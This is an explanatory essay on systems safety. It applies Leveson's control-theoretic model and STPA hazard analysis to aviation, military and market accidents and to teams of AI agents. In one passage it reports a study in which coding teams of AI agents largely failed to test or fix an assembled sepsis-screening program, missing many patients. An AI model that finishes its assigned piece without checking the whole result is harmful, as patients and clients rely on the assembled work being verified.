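# When interacting controllers or AI agents can be analysed as one agent for safety

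## Controllers, control structures and agents

Safety engineers look for ways a technology can cause harm and try to remove or control them. For much of the field's history, they looked mainly for parts that break. But some accidents happen while every part works and everyone does their job, because the harm comes from how the parts interact. Groups of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks over many steps) can go wrong in the same way. An analyst can study such a group as a system of interacting parts, which is ordinary safety engineering. She can also treat the whole group as a single agent with goals of its own, but this needs an extra argument. Stating that argument requires some vocabulary from control engineering and a working idea of what an agent is.

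### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out an influential account of such accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when whatever should control the system does not keep it within safe limits. Leveson uses "control" very broadly, to include thermostats, fences, maintenance schedules, regulators and company culture.

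The basic unit is a loop in which a controller acts on a process to keep it within limits, using feedback about the process. The controller can be a person, team, program or AI agent. When someone drives on a motorway, the driver is the controller, the moving car is the controlled process, and pressing a pedal is a control action. The speedometer and the view through the windscreen supply feedback. The driver uses it to maintain a process model, a mental picture that includes the car's speed, the distance to the next car and whether the road is dry. The driver's control algorithm is the rule that turns this picture into action, such as "brake when the gap falls below two seconds". A program has variables and code where the driver has beliefs and habits, but Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, use the same diagram for both, with the controller above the process,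 a downward arrow for actions and an upward arrow for feedback.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists four requirements for control: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. A driver whose brakes have failed lacks the means to act, and one in thick fog can't observe the road. Someone who mistakes an icy road for a dry one has a wrong model, and Leveson thinks wrong process models explain most accidents in which no component failed. The model also lets a controller act before feedback arrives. An experienced driver presses the accelerator at the foot of a hill without waiting for the speedometer to drop.

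Most real systems have many control loops stacked in layers. In a modern car, an anti-lock unit reads the wheel speeds and pulses the brakes during a skid, so the driver controls a controller. The police and the authority that sets speed limits are above the driver, and they learn about driving from patrols and accident statistics. A legislature is above them. The control structure consists of all these controllers, the actions each can take, and the feedback each receives. Height in the diagram represents authority. Anything in the middle is a controller of what is below it and a controlled process for what is above it. Process models usually get broader and coarser towards the top. For example, the authority that sets the speed limit doesn't know the gap in front of any particular car.

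In these diagrams, Leveson and Thomas draw a downward arrow wherever a channel for commands exists, whether or not the commands are obeyed. They then ask what happens if a command never arrives or has no effect. The structure doesn't have to be a single chain. Two controllers can act on the same process with neither in charge of the other, which allows fast, independent action but also lets each assume that the other is handling it.

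All of this applies whether the controller is human or mechanical. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, define a controller as an algorithm, a person or an organisation. They applied Leveson's method to a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The concepts carried over, with adaptations for opaque models and complex outputs. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI system can also occupy two places in the diagram at once, because it controls something and people control it. Their framework deals with a simple loop, and they list systems with several AI agents, and systems with no single controller, among the cases it does not yet fully address.

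### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as injury, damage, a failed mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. For the driver, the loss is a crash in which someone gets hurt, and the hazard is being closer to another vehicle than a safe stopping distance. Many people tailgate all the way home without crashing. They are in a hazardous state the whole time, but the worst-case surroundings, such as a sudden stop ahead, never occur.

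Engineers distinguish hazards from losses, and focus on hazards, because a driver can't control whether the car in front stops suddenly but can usually adjust the gap. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold if a loss is to be avoided. For example, the car must keep a safe stopping distance from other vehicles. If the gap becomes too small, a further constraint requires the driver to notice and restore a safe distance.

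An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds, and they hold that there are no others. With the brake pedal they look like this:

- **Withheld.** Traffic ahead comes to a halt and the driver doesn't brake.
- **Given when it should not be.** The driver brakes hard on an open road with a lorry close behind.
- **Mistimed.** The driver brakes for the halted traffic, but a second too late.
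- **Held for the wrong length of time.** The driver brakes promptly, then lifts off before the car has slowed enough.

Whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. Braking can be safe or unsafe depending on what is in front of the vehicle and what is behind it, and designers would leave out an action that was unsafe in every context. Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, so a command that switches off a power supply can come too late but can't last too long. Hazard analysis looks around the control loop for possible causes of each unsafe action, such as a rule that doesn't fit the situation or a sensor that reports late.

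### Why reliable parts do not guarantee safety

*Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. In the book's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, even though the brakes work as designed. Similarly, a chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxins into the air. Unreliable behaviour can also prevent accidents, as operators have sometimes done by ignoring a prescribed procedure that didn't fit the circumstances.

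Safety is an emergent property of a system, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but to judge whether the valve is safe, she needs to know what plant it sits in and what the other components do. (Leveson concedes that this contrast is slightly oversimplified, since heat or magnetic interference can change a part's reliability too.) Engineers can often explain an emergent property once they know the parts and how they interact.

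Some properties of a whole can be found by adding up those of its parts. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an object's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. They say this method requires that the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops among them, and that their interactions can be examined in pairs. Traffic breaks these conditions because each driver brakes in response to the driver in front. So did the hire cars on a ferry in Washington state. Their anti-theft devices correctly detected that the cars were moving with their engines off and disabled all the cars, so the ferry service had to wait for tow trucks.

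Organisations have the same problem. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety, such as making products or launching spacecraft. Employees can serve that purpose very reliably and compromise safety in the process. The paper was responding to researchers who looked to highly reliable organisations as a model for safety.

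### What an agent is

An agent, in the thin sense used here, is something whose behaviour is well predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal. If you know that a driver wants to get home and that the bridge is closed, you can predict a detour without knowing anything about the driver's brain. Something can be an agent in this sense without being conscious, understanding anything or being morally responsible.

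Agency of this kind comes in degrees, so knowing that something is a controller tells you very little about how much of an agent it is. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, its set temperature, and you can predict from it that the heating will come on when the room gets cold. But if a window is open in winter, the thermostat will keep the heating on, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would close the window. Assuming a goal lets you predict little about the thermostat that you couldn't have predicted from its wiring diagram, but it lets you predict a great deal about the driver, even in situations nobody had listed in advance.

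An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, choosing its actions as it goes. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent consists of a language model, a written role, a set of tools (such as tools for reading files, running code or sending messages) and a list of the other agents it can reach. Some agents also start with a task. When a task or message arrives, the agent reads it, uses its tools until it has finished its turn, and then waits for the next one. A multi-agent system is several AI agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another, whether they cooperate, compete or have no prior relationship.

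### One system, one box, one agent

People run together three different claims about a group.

The weakest claim is that the group is one system. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that work jointly towards a shared goal. They add that a system is an abstraction in the observer's mind, and that different people can give the same thing different purposes. To a traveller an airport is for getting somewhere, to an airline it is for loading and unloading aircraft, and to the shops it is for bringing in customers. Even a shoe, a star and a locomotive would make a system if someone could think of a purpose for considering them together. Because the goal can belong entirely to the observer, a system need not be an agent. Very little is needed to call a group one system, and safety engineers do it every time they draw a boundary.

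A separate claim is that an analyst may draw the group as one box. For an airliner's two or three pilots, Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a single box marked "flight crew" to keep the diagram simple. This is a choice about detail, and the analyst can reverse it as soon as it matters that one pilot knows something the other doesn't. It doesn't imply that the crew has a mind of its own, or even that its members agree.

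The claim that the group is one agent is much stronger, because it is about the world and can be false. It means that you can predict the group's behaviour well by assigning a goal to the group as a whole, and that doing so reveals something you would miss by looking only at the members and the links between them. A group that meets this standard is a collective agent.

One of the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built shows how some of the claims can be true without the others. It has a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divides the job into eight modules and gives one to each coder. The coders can't communicate directly, and no member can see another's reasoning or chat history. They share only the manager's instructions and a common folder of files. The team must write a program that decides, for each intensive-care patient, whether to treat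 for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or to discharge. Under the instructions, the program should catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 per cent, at $4,000 each already comes to $1,080 per patient across the whole group. The researchers compared how the team handled this conflict with how a single agent handled it when doing the whole job.

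With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the lone agent's. Two less capable models showed gaps of about five points or less, so teamwork does not always lower detection this much. The transcripts suggest that the large gap arose because the Mythos teams were less likely than the lone agent to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks, which the researchers note can be sensible for an agent that has been told what its task is.

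This team is plainly one system. Its members work towards a shared goal on a shared product, and the proportion of patients that the finished program misses is a property of the whole that no single module has. An analyst could also draw the team as one box between the client and the program. But you would predict its behaviour badly if you treated it as a single agent trying to strike the balance that the same model strikes alone, because you would expect such an agent to try out its finished program. You would predict it better by assuming nine agents, most of which are trying to complete a module.

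I don't think the evidence favours treating the team as an agent with a different goal, such as saving money by missing sepsis cases. Average cost is also a property of the assembled program, so a team that wanted to save money would have just as much reason to run the program and check.

The smaller number of checks is consistent with a group in which no one was overseeing the whole. This evidence isn't decisive, because an agent that conserves resources might also be careless, and because Srinivasan and colleagues were trying to explain a gap in safety rather than settle whether a team is an agent.

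An investigator would look for different things under the two readings. If the team were an agent that preferred thrift, the investigator would need to find and change that preference, yet the same model catches far more of the patients when it works alone. If the team is read as a system, the investigator would examine its control structure instead. No coder was assigned to check the assembled program. The manager had read the full task and could run the program, but it had no tools for editing files, so it could repair a fault only by getting a coder to do it.

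## Accidents caused by interaction between controllers

Outside the laboratory, groups of controllers have also caused disasters that no member wanted, and investigators have reconstructed some of these almost second by second. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002. US fighters shot down two US helicopters over Iraq in 1994. In May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered. People made mistakes and broke rules in the first two cases, so neither was purely a case of controllers that each worked correctly but interacted badly. Even so, listing the mistakes doesn't explain why they combined to cause a disaster.

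### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German aircraft accident investigation bureau (BFU).

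Each crew had two sources of instructions, the Zurich controller and TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). TCAS is an onboard unit that queries nearby aircraft electronically and calculates how soon they will be at their closest. At that altitude, it gives a traffic warning when 48 seconds remain and a command to climb or descend when 35 seconds remain. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS can't fly the aircraft, so it depends on the pilots following its commands.

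The last 50 seconds went as follows.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | Captain orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain begins one | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew continues down | |
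| 29 | | Crew acknowledges the repeated instruction | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent | | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Crew does not react to the report | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew continues down | |

The Zurich controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. He had to move to a second workstation with a different radio frequency to handle a delayed Airbus approaching a regional airport, and he also lost time to a faulty telephone. By the time he noticed the conflict between the Tupolev and the Boeing, it was a minute too late for a normal descent to preserve the required separation. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.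 He didn't know that the Boeing was descending too. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, other transmissions drowned out the Boeing's report, and his radar didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display and had seen it through the window. They were waiting for someone to resolve the conflict when the controller told them to descend. Seven seconds after he started speaking, TCAS told them to climb. The copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed this out, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU thinks the captain may have trusted air traffic control more than TCAS, or may not have known that the other aircraft would normally get the opposite command, but it could not determine which. The Boeing's captain correctly followed his TCAS command to descend.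 His copilot had left his seat shortly before, and the crew could not report the descent on a free frequency until 23 seconds after the command.

Neither aircraft had a technical defect, and neither TCAS unit showed signs of malfunction. The Zurich radar was running in a reduced mode during maintenance, without a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. BFU judged the remaining functions sufficient for safe operation. Either aircraft's descent would have separated the two if the other had stayed level, but because both descended, they stayed at almost the same height throughout the descent.

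Examining each person separately reveals more. BFU lists the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS command as the immediate causes, but it also lists causes in the wider system, including inconsistent rules. One document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warned pilots never to manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command, while another left them free to use their own judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres, yet it also ranked air traffic control's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew had no clear rule to follow when the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions.

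The safeguards also depended on each other in ways that are easy to miss. Air traffic controllers in Karlsruhe, who handled the neighbouring airspace, received an alert about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, where technicians had disconnected the main lines. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and he was the person they couldn't reach. (BFU defends their decision, because a broadcast would have confused everyone and probably would not have prevented the collision.)

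If a crew went the wrong way, TCAS could reverse both commands, but only under several conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Because the Boeing's crew was obeying TCAS and the Tupolev's crew was following the controller, both aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and their height difference stayed below 100 feet. TCAS could have passed a test in which one crew disobeyed its command but the aircraft descended at different rates.

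The two TCAS units are the best candidate here for treatment as one agent. They made a joint choice and announced one half of it in each cockpit, much as a single controller with two loudspeakers would. Thinking of them this way is useful because a pilot who hears "climb" can infer that the other crew is hearing "descend", which the Tupolev's captain may not have known. But this inference follows from the coordination rule, and someone who knows the rule learns nothing more by adding that the pair has a goal. The coordination was also incomplete, since it did not cover the later commands to climb or descend faster, which came 14 seconds apart.

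The single-agent reading is worse if the group also includes the pilots and the Zurich controller. Everyone in that group wanted to avoid a collision, so if they were one agent with that goal, you would expect one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Explaining why that didn't happen requires looking at the divisions within the group. The TCAS units coordinated with each other, the controller coordinated with the Tupolev's crew, and neither side had a channel for learning in time what the other was doing.

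BFU's recommendations address those divisions. Pilots should follow TCAS whatever the air traffic controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and ICAO should develop a way to send TCAS commands automatically to the ground. ICAO has since accepted that TCAS takes priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's analysis of the accident. The changes give one source of instructions priority and supply missing feedback without requiring anyone's goals to change.

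### The Black Hawk shootdown

The aircraft over Überlingen belonged to separate companies from different countries. In the accident over Iraq, the lines of communication failed even though everyone involved served in one military operation under one commander.

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition patrolled a no-fly zone in northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people on board. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey traced the accident through the control structure, using Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control.

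An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, was supposed to track all the aircraft and keep their pilots informed. On board, an en route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, a second controller handled aircraft inside it, and a senior officer had to approve any attack. Apart from the AWACS, the Army helicopters and Air Force fighters reported through separate chains of command that met only near the top of the operation.

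The written rules required fighters to check the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. The Black Hawks had an exception because they often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exception. The helicopters landed at Zakhu and then flew deep into the zone. Their pilots were still transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone, since they didn't know a separate code applied inside. The en route controller thought they were near the boundary. They had reported their destination by its code name, but he didn't know which city it meant and didn't look it up. Mountains then blocked the radar, and the symbol that marked the aircraft as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens.

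Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot detected something flying low and slowly. His equipment queried it for the zone's code and got no match. A second kind of query got the right answer only briefly. The AWACS crew first told him they had no radar contact there, and later that they did, but did not mention that it might be friendly. He flew past to look and mistook the aircraft for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq also flew. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds and were not shown in any of his training pictures. His wingman radioed "tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters. The leader took this as confirmation that they were Iraqi, and both pilots fired.

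Most of the false beliefs here were about what other people knew or were doing. The senior officer on the AWACS expected the F-15 pilots to ask him before attacking an unidentified aircraft, as the rules required, but some pilots believed that, if a threat was imminent, they could decide for themselves. The operation's commander had good reasons for thinking that the coordination was working. He had flown as a passenger in the Army helicopters and had the impression that the AWACS was tracking them. He also flew F-16 fighters, and the helicopter schedules were in his squadron's briefings, so he assumed that every squadron got them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to obtain the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s stayed higher, and their leader had not asked for the schedules.

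Local practices had also moved away from the written plan. The en route controller would normally hand an aircraft over to the zone controller at the boundary, but AWACS crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues suggest that the crews found two handovers wasteful for aircraft that usually stayed near the boundary and soon left. The practice worked until the day the helicopters flew further into the zone.

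The radios were also mismatched. The F-15s had new radios that resisted jamming, and the Black Hawks did not. Army pilots therefore stayed on the en route frequency inside the zone, and someone had described this to the commander as a safety measure. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft for which they should switch off the anti-jamming mode, but it didn't include Black Hawks. Both arrangements looked sensible to the people who made them, but together they left the two groups of pilots unable to talk to each other.

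Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000), calls this process practical drift. In his account, each unit adapts the written rules to its daily work but assumes that the other units still follow them. The mismatch does no harm as long as the units seldom depend on each other. When they suddenly have to, people act on assumptions about how their colleagues work that are years out of date.

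Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but dispute some details. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated the two AWACS controllers from their usual neighbouring seats. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally kept helicopters with the en route controller even when the two sat side by side. Whether the remedy is a repaired terminal or a new procedure depends on which account is right. The pilots' motives are also uncertain. Snook notes that pilots rarely had a chance at combat in peacetime, and the commander thought the lead pilot may have hurried because F-16s were about to arrive and might take the credit. The pilots' testimony can't settle the question, because they faced possible charges of negligent homicide and their explanations changed considerably within a week. If ambition played a part, better coordination would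 have removed only some of the danger.

The official investigations identified over 130 mistakes and no single cause. A list of mistakes doesn't show how much each one mattered, because that depended on what everyone else did. Correcting one might have changed nothing. For example, the accident board blamed the failure of the second query on the helicopters' wrong code, but an Air Force analysis found that the query should have worked with any code, and nobody has fully explained why it didn't. By contrast, one sentence from the AWACS crew about friendly helicopters could have made most of the other mistakes harmless.

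The coalition force is a better candidate for a single agent than the group at Überlingen, but treating it as one is misleading for the shootdown. The force had a mission, a commander and rules for carrying out the mission, and you could have predicted much of its behaviour from its aims, such as that fighters would sweep the zone each morning and challenge Iraqi aircraft. However, the en route controller knew that there were Black Hawks in or near the zone. If the force was one agent, it knew this too, and it's baffling that it fired on them. Looking at the members separately explains this, because the person who had the information was not the person with the missiles. An organisation may behave like an agent over months of planning but not during the few minutes of an interception.

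### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The traders in the crash of 6 May 2010 had no shared mission and no commander. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, then recovered its losses. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

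The investigation centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. About 250 firms traded it between 2 and 3 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Each trader or trading program can be treated as a controller of its own holdings, with prices and trading volumes as feedback. None had authority over the others. The exchange could interrupt trading for everyone but didn't decide who bought or sold.

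Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and many were holding back. By early afternoon, the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

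High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They don't usually hold much for long, and they soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. Contracts changed hands many times without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them, which researchers call a "hot potato" effect. In the four minutes from 2:41, the price fell by about 3 per cent. *The Flash Crash*, a later article in the *Journal of Finance*, quotes the regulators' figures for what followed. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and at 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

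The selling program used volume as its only information about the market. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, so the program sold faster just as buyers became scarce. Kyle, a co-author of the article, argues in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

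A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the feedback can be. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves whatever the program does, and the program's instruction is always to sell 9 per cent of total volume. If nobody resells the program's contracts, its steady selling rate *s*, in contracts a minute, is given by *s* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *s*), which is about 990. If each contract it sells changes hands five more times within the minute, the total volume becomes 10,000 + 6*s*, and the steady rate roughly doubles to 1,960. With nine further trades per contract, it reaches 9,000. Above about ten, there is no steady rate, and the program sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts or buyers.

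This would have been hard to find by checking each part separately. The selling program followed its users' instructions. High-frequency traders followed the same pattern that afternoon as on the previous three days. Kyle calculates that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, although they softened the fall at first by buying and then worsened it by selling. Someone testing any of these programs on data from an ordinary day would have seen nothing unusual.

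The choice of program did matter. Once in the preceding year, the same fund company had made a sale of similar size with a program that took account of price and time as well as volume, as The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports. The later program can therefore fairly be called badly designed for its surroundings, but the design was dangerous because of how other traders would respond, which wasn't in the program's specification. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concludes that "there was no one culprit". He adds that the shock spread as traders who profit from price differences moved to other markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall from futures to shares.

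It's hard to find a goal that would have helped anyone predict this crash, although people often talk about markets as if they were agents that panic or punish. If the market had the goal of lower prices, a five-second pause should not have stopped the fall. A short pause can stop a feedback loop, because it gives buyers time to return and keeps each sale from immediately prompting another. The pause doesn't prove that no goal could fit, but the selling rule, the fast traders' habits and the shortage of buyers explain both the fall and the recovery, and a goal for the whole market adds nothing to that explanation.

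### Complexity, drift and inadequate control

Three theorists offer general explanations of accidents like these, and they emphasise different things. None of them needs the group to be an agent.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. They also have tight coupling, meaning they have so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity.

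The market crash fits this description well, because traders' programs interacted in an unplanned loop and the buyers ran out within minutes. Überlingen fits Perrow's warning about safeguards, since TCAS was an extra layer of protection that conflicted with an older one. The shootdown fits less well, because the coalition's rules of engagement deliberately slowed down any attack to give people time to check. The F-15 pilots partly created the tight coupling themselves by attacking without waiting for approval.

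The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it is hard to test. Any accident can be taken to confirm that the system was too complex and tightly coupled, and even twenty safe years can be explained by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. Defenders can answer that the theory also predicts that loosening the coupling will make accidents of this kind less likely, and that engineers can measure slack beforehand, for example as the number of seconds available for a correction. The five-second pause in E-mini trading gives this prediction a little support. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker. Dulac and colleagues object that he considers hardly any engineering remedy except redundancy, meaning backup parts. Requiring pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with ground controllers, for example, makes the system simpler without adding a backup part.

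Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in how systems become dangerous over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as having three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or operation becomes unsafe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest to see.

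Rasmussen's account is especially useful for groups because one person's safety boundary depends on what others are doing. At Zurich, letting one controller rest made night shifts more comfortable and usually caused no trouble, because a single controller could handle the light traffic with his normal equipment and telephones. On the night of the accident, technicians took some of that equipment and some of the phone lines out of service. The controllers had not read the notice about the work, and reading it would not have shown them what they would lose. The resting arrangement and the maintenance would each have been easier to justify without the other. Dropping handovers on the AWACS was likewise safe only while helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone.

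Near misses can reveal the boundary before an accident happens. This is the best reply to critics who object that drift is hard to recognise until afterwards. They can argue that workers constantly change procedures, and that many of the changes are improvements, so calling the fatal ones "drift" may only relabel them. But in May 2001, the same Zurich controller had let two aircraft get too close while working without a second controller. The company held a 30-minute discussion with him and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but it continued to let controllers work alone at night. In Iraq, helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and there had been so many close calls that officers held a safety meeting the week before. These warnings show that people had evidence of the danger beforehand, though not that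 anyone could have predicted the exact accident. Rasmussen's theory explains much less about the market crash, where the selling rule was dangerous from the start.

In Leveson's model, slow drift is one of several ways control can fail, along with missing feedback, wrong process models and confusion over who is responsible. This makes her account more specific than Perrow's. He would say that the operation in Iraq was complex, while she can point out that a reorganisation after September 1991 removed the post responsible for coordinating Army and Air Force flights and created no other channel for doing so.

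With this approach, an analyst can find inadequate control in any accident simply because the accident happened. It also tends to produce long lists of control problems without showing which mattered most. It can even present a policy proposal as a cause. Saying that the market crashed because nobody controlled the combined effect of the trading programs assumes that someone should have, and traders and regulators could reasonably disagree about that.

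Leveson and colleagues have a partial answer. They say they aim to find factors that people can change, and for that purpose a long list is less of a problem than a short one that omits the missing coordination post. Their claims are also easier to check than one would expect from the general formula. For example, an investigator can find out whether the F-15 pilots had the helicopter schedule. But the method doesn't measure how much each factor contributed. To estimate that, an analyst has to consider what would have happened if the factor had been different. BFU did this for one factor at Überlingen, assuming that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS and climbed if the Zurich controller had not told them to descend first.

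## Hazard analysis with several controllers

Designers have to find dangerous interactions before anyone gets hurt, so they can't work backwards from a known accident as investigators do. Leveson and her colleagues built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on STAMP for this purpose. In basic STPA, an analyst examines one controller's actions at a time. Engineers have since extended the method to controllers that share a process.

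### The four steps of STPA

Suppose an AI agent, agent A, maintains an online shop's checkout service. It can deploy or withdraw changes to the service, and a scanner alerts it to security holes. An engineer could analyse this arrangement in the four steps that Leveson and Thomas describe, returning to an earlier step whenever a later one revealed something she had missed.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by listing losses, hazards and safety constraints. One loss here is the theft of customers' card details. The hazard is that the service runs with a known security hole, and the constraint is that it must not run with one. Hazards at this stage describe the whole system and don't mention faulty parts, because an analyst who starts from one cause can easily overlook others.

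Next, she draws the control structure. She gives each controller its responsibilities, works out the information it needs to carry them out, and checks that it gets it. Agent A is responsible for closing holes, so its process model has to include which holes are open, and the scanner has to report them. Sometimes she can find a flaw from the drawing alone, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to resolve the conflict.

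In the third step, the engineer goes through each command and asks when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be unsafe. She describes each unsafe action by its controller, the kind of unsafe action, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, agent A might fail to deploy its fix while a hole is open, which would leave the service exposed. Inverting this gives the constraint that agent A must deploy its fix while a hole is open. She keeps the unsafe action on her list even if the shop has a backup such as a firewall, because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup might not work.

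Finally, she looks for loss scenarios, which are ways the hazards could arise. In some, a controller acts unsafely, for instance because the scanner's alert sat in a queue for an hour. In others, a safe action has no effect, as when agent A deploys the fix but the server rejects it without reporting an error. She can then derive a requirement from each scenario, such as that the server must confirm every deployment.

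Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, often involving software. They are describing their own method, and finding more scenarios is only better if the extra ones matter. They also mention more persuasive cases, in which an accident had already happened, the analysts had not been told about it, and only STPA found the cause.

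### Adding a second controller

Now suppose the shop adds agent B, which has the same job. When the scanner finds a hole, each agent writes its own fix. Either fix closes the hole, but if both are live, the service charges some customers twice.

If the engineer analyses agent B as she analysed agent A, she gets the same constraint, that B must deploy its fix while a hole is open. If both agents obey, both will deploy and customers will be charged twice. She can improve the constraint by adding the other agent to the context, so that each must deploy only if the other's fix isn't live. But both agents might read the alert at the same moment, see that neither fix is live, and deploy. She could notice this problem while using basic STPA, but the method doesn't require her to look for it.

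Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, propose a more systematic search. The analyst lists every combination of commands that the controllers could give or withhold, and asks which combinations would lead to a hazard in a given context. This is the list for the two agents when the service has an open hole:

| Agent A's fix | Agent B's fix | Result |
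|---|---|---|
| Not live | Not live | Unsafe: attackers can use the hole |
| Not live | Live | Safe |
| Live | Not live | Safe |
| Live | Live | Unsafe: some customers pay twice |

You can't tell from agent A's column alone whether the service is safe. Agent A's fix is live in one safe row and one unsafe row, and every other entry also appears in one of each. The constraint therefore applies to the pair, which must have exactly one fix live while the hole is open. The shop could enforce this by giving agent A five minutes to act before agent B may step in, or by installing a lock that accepts only one fix at a time.

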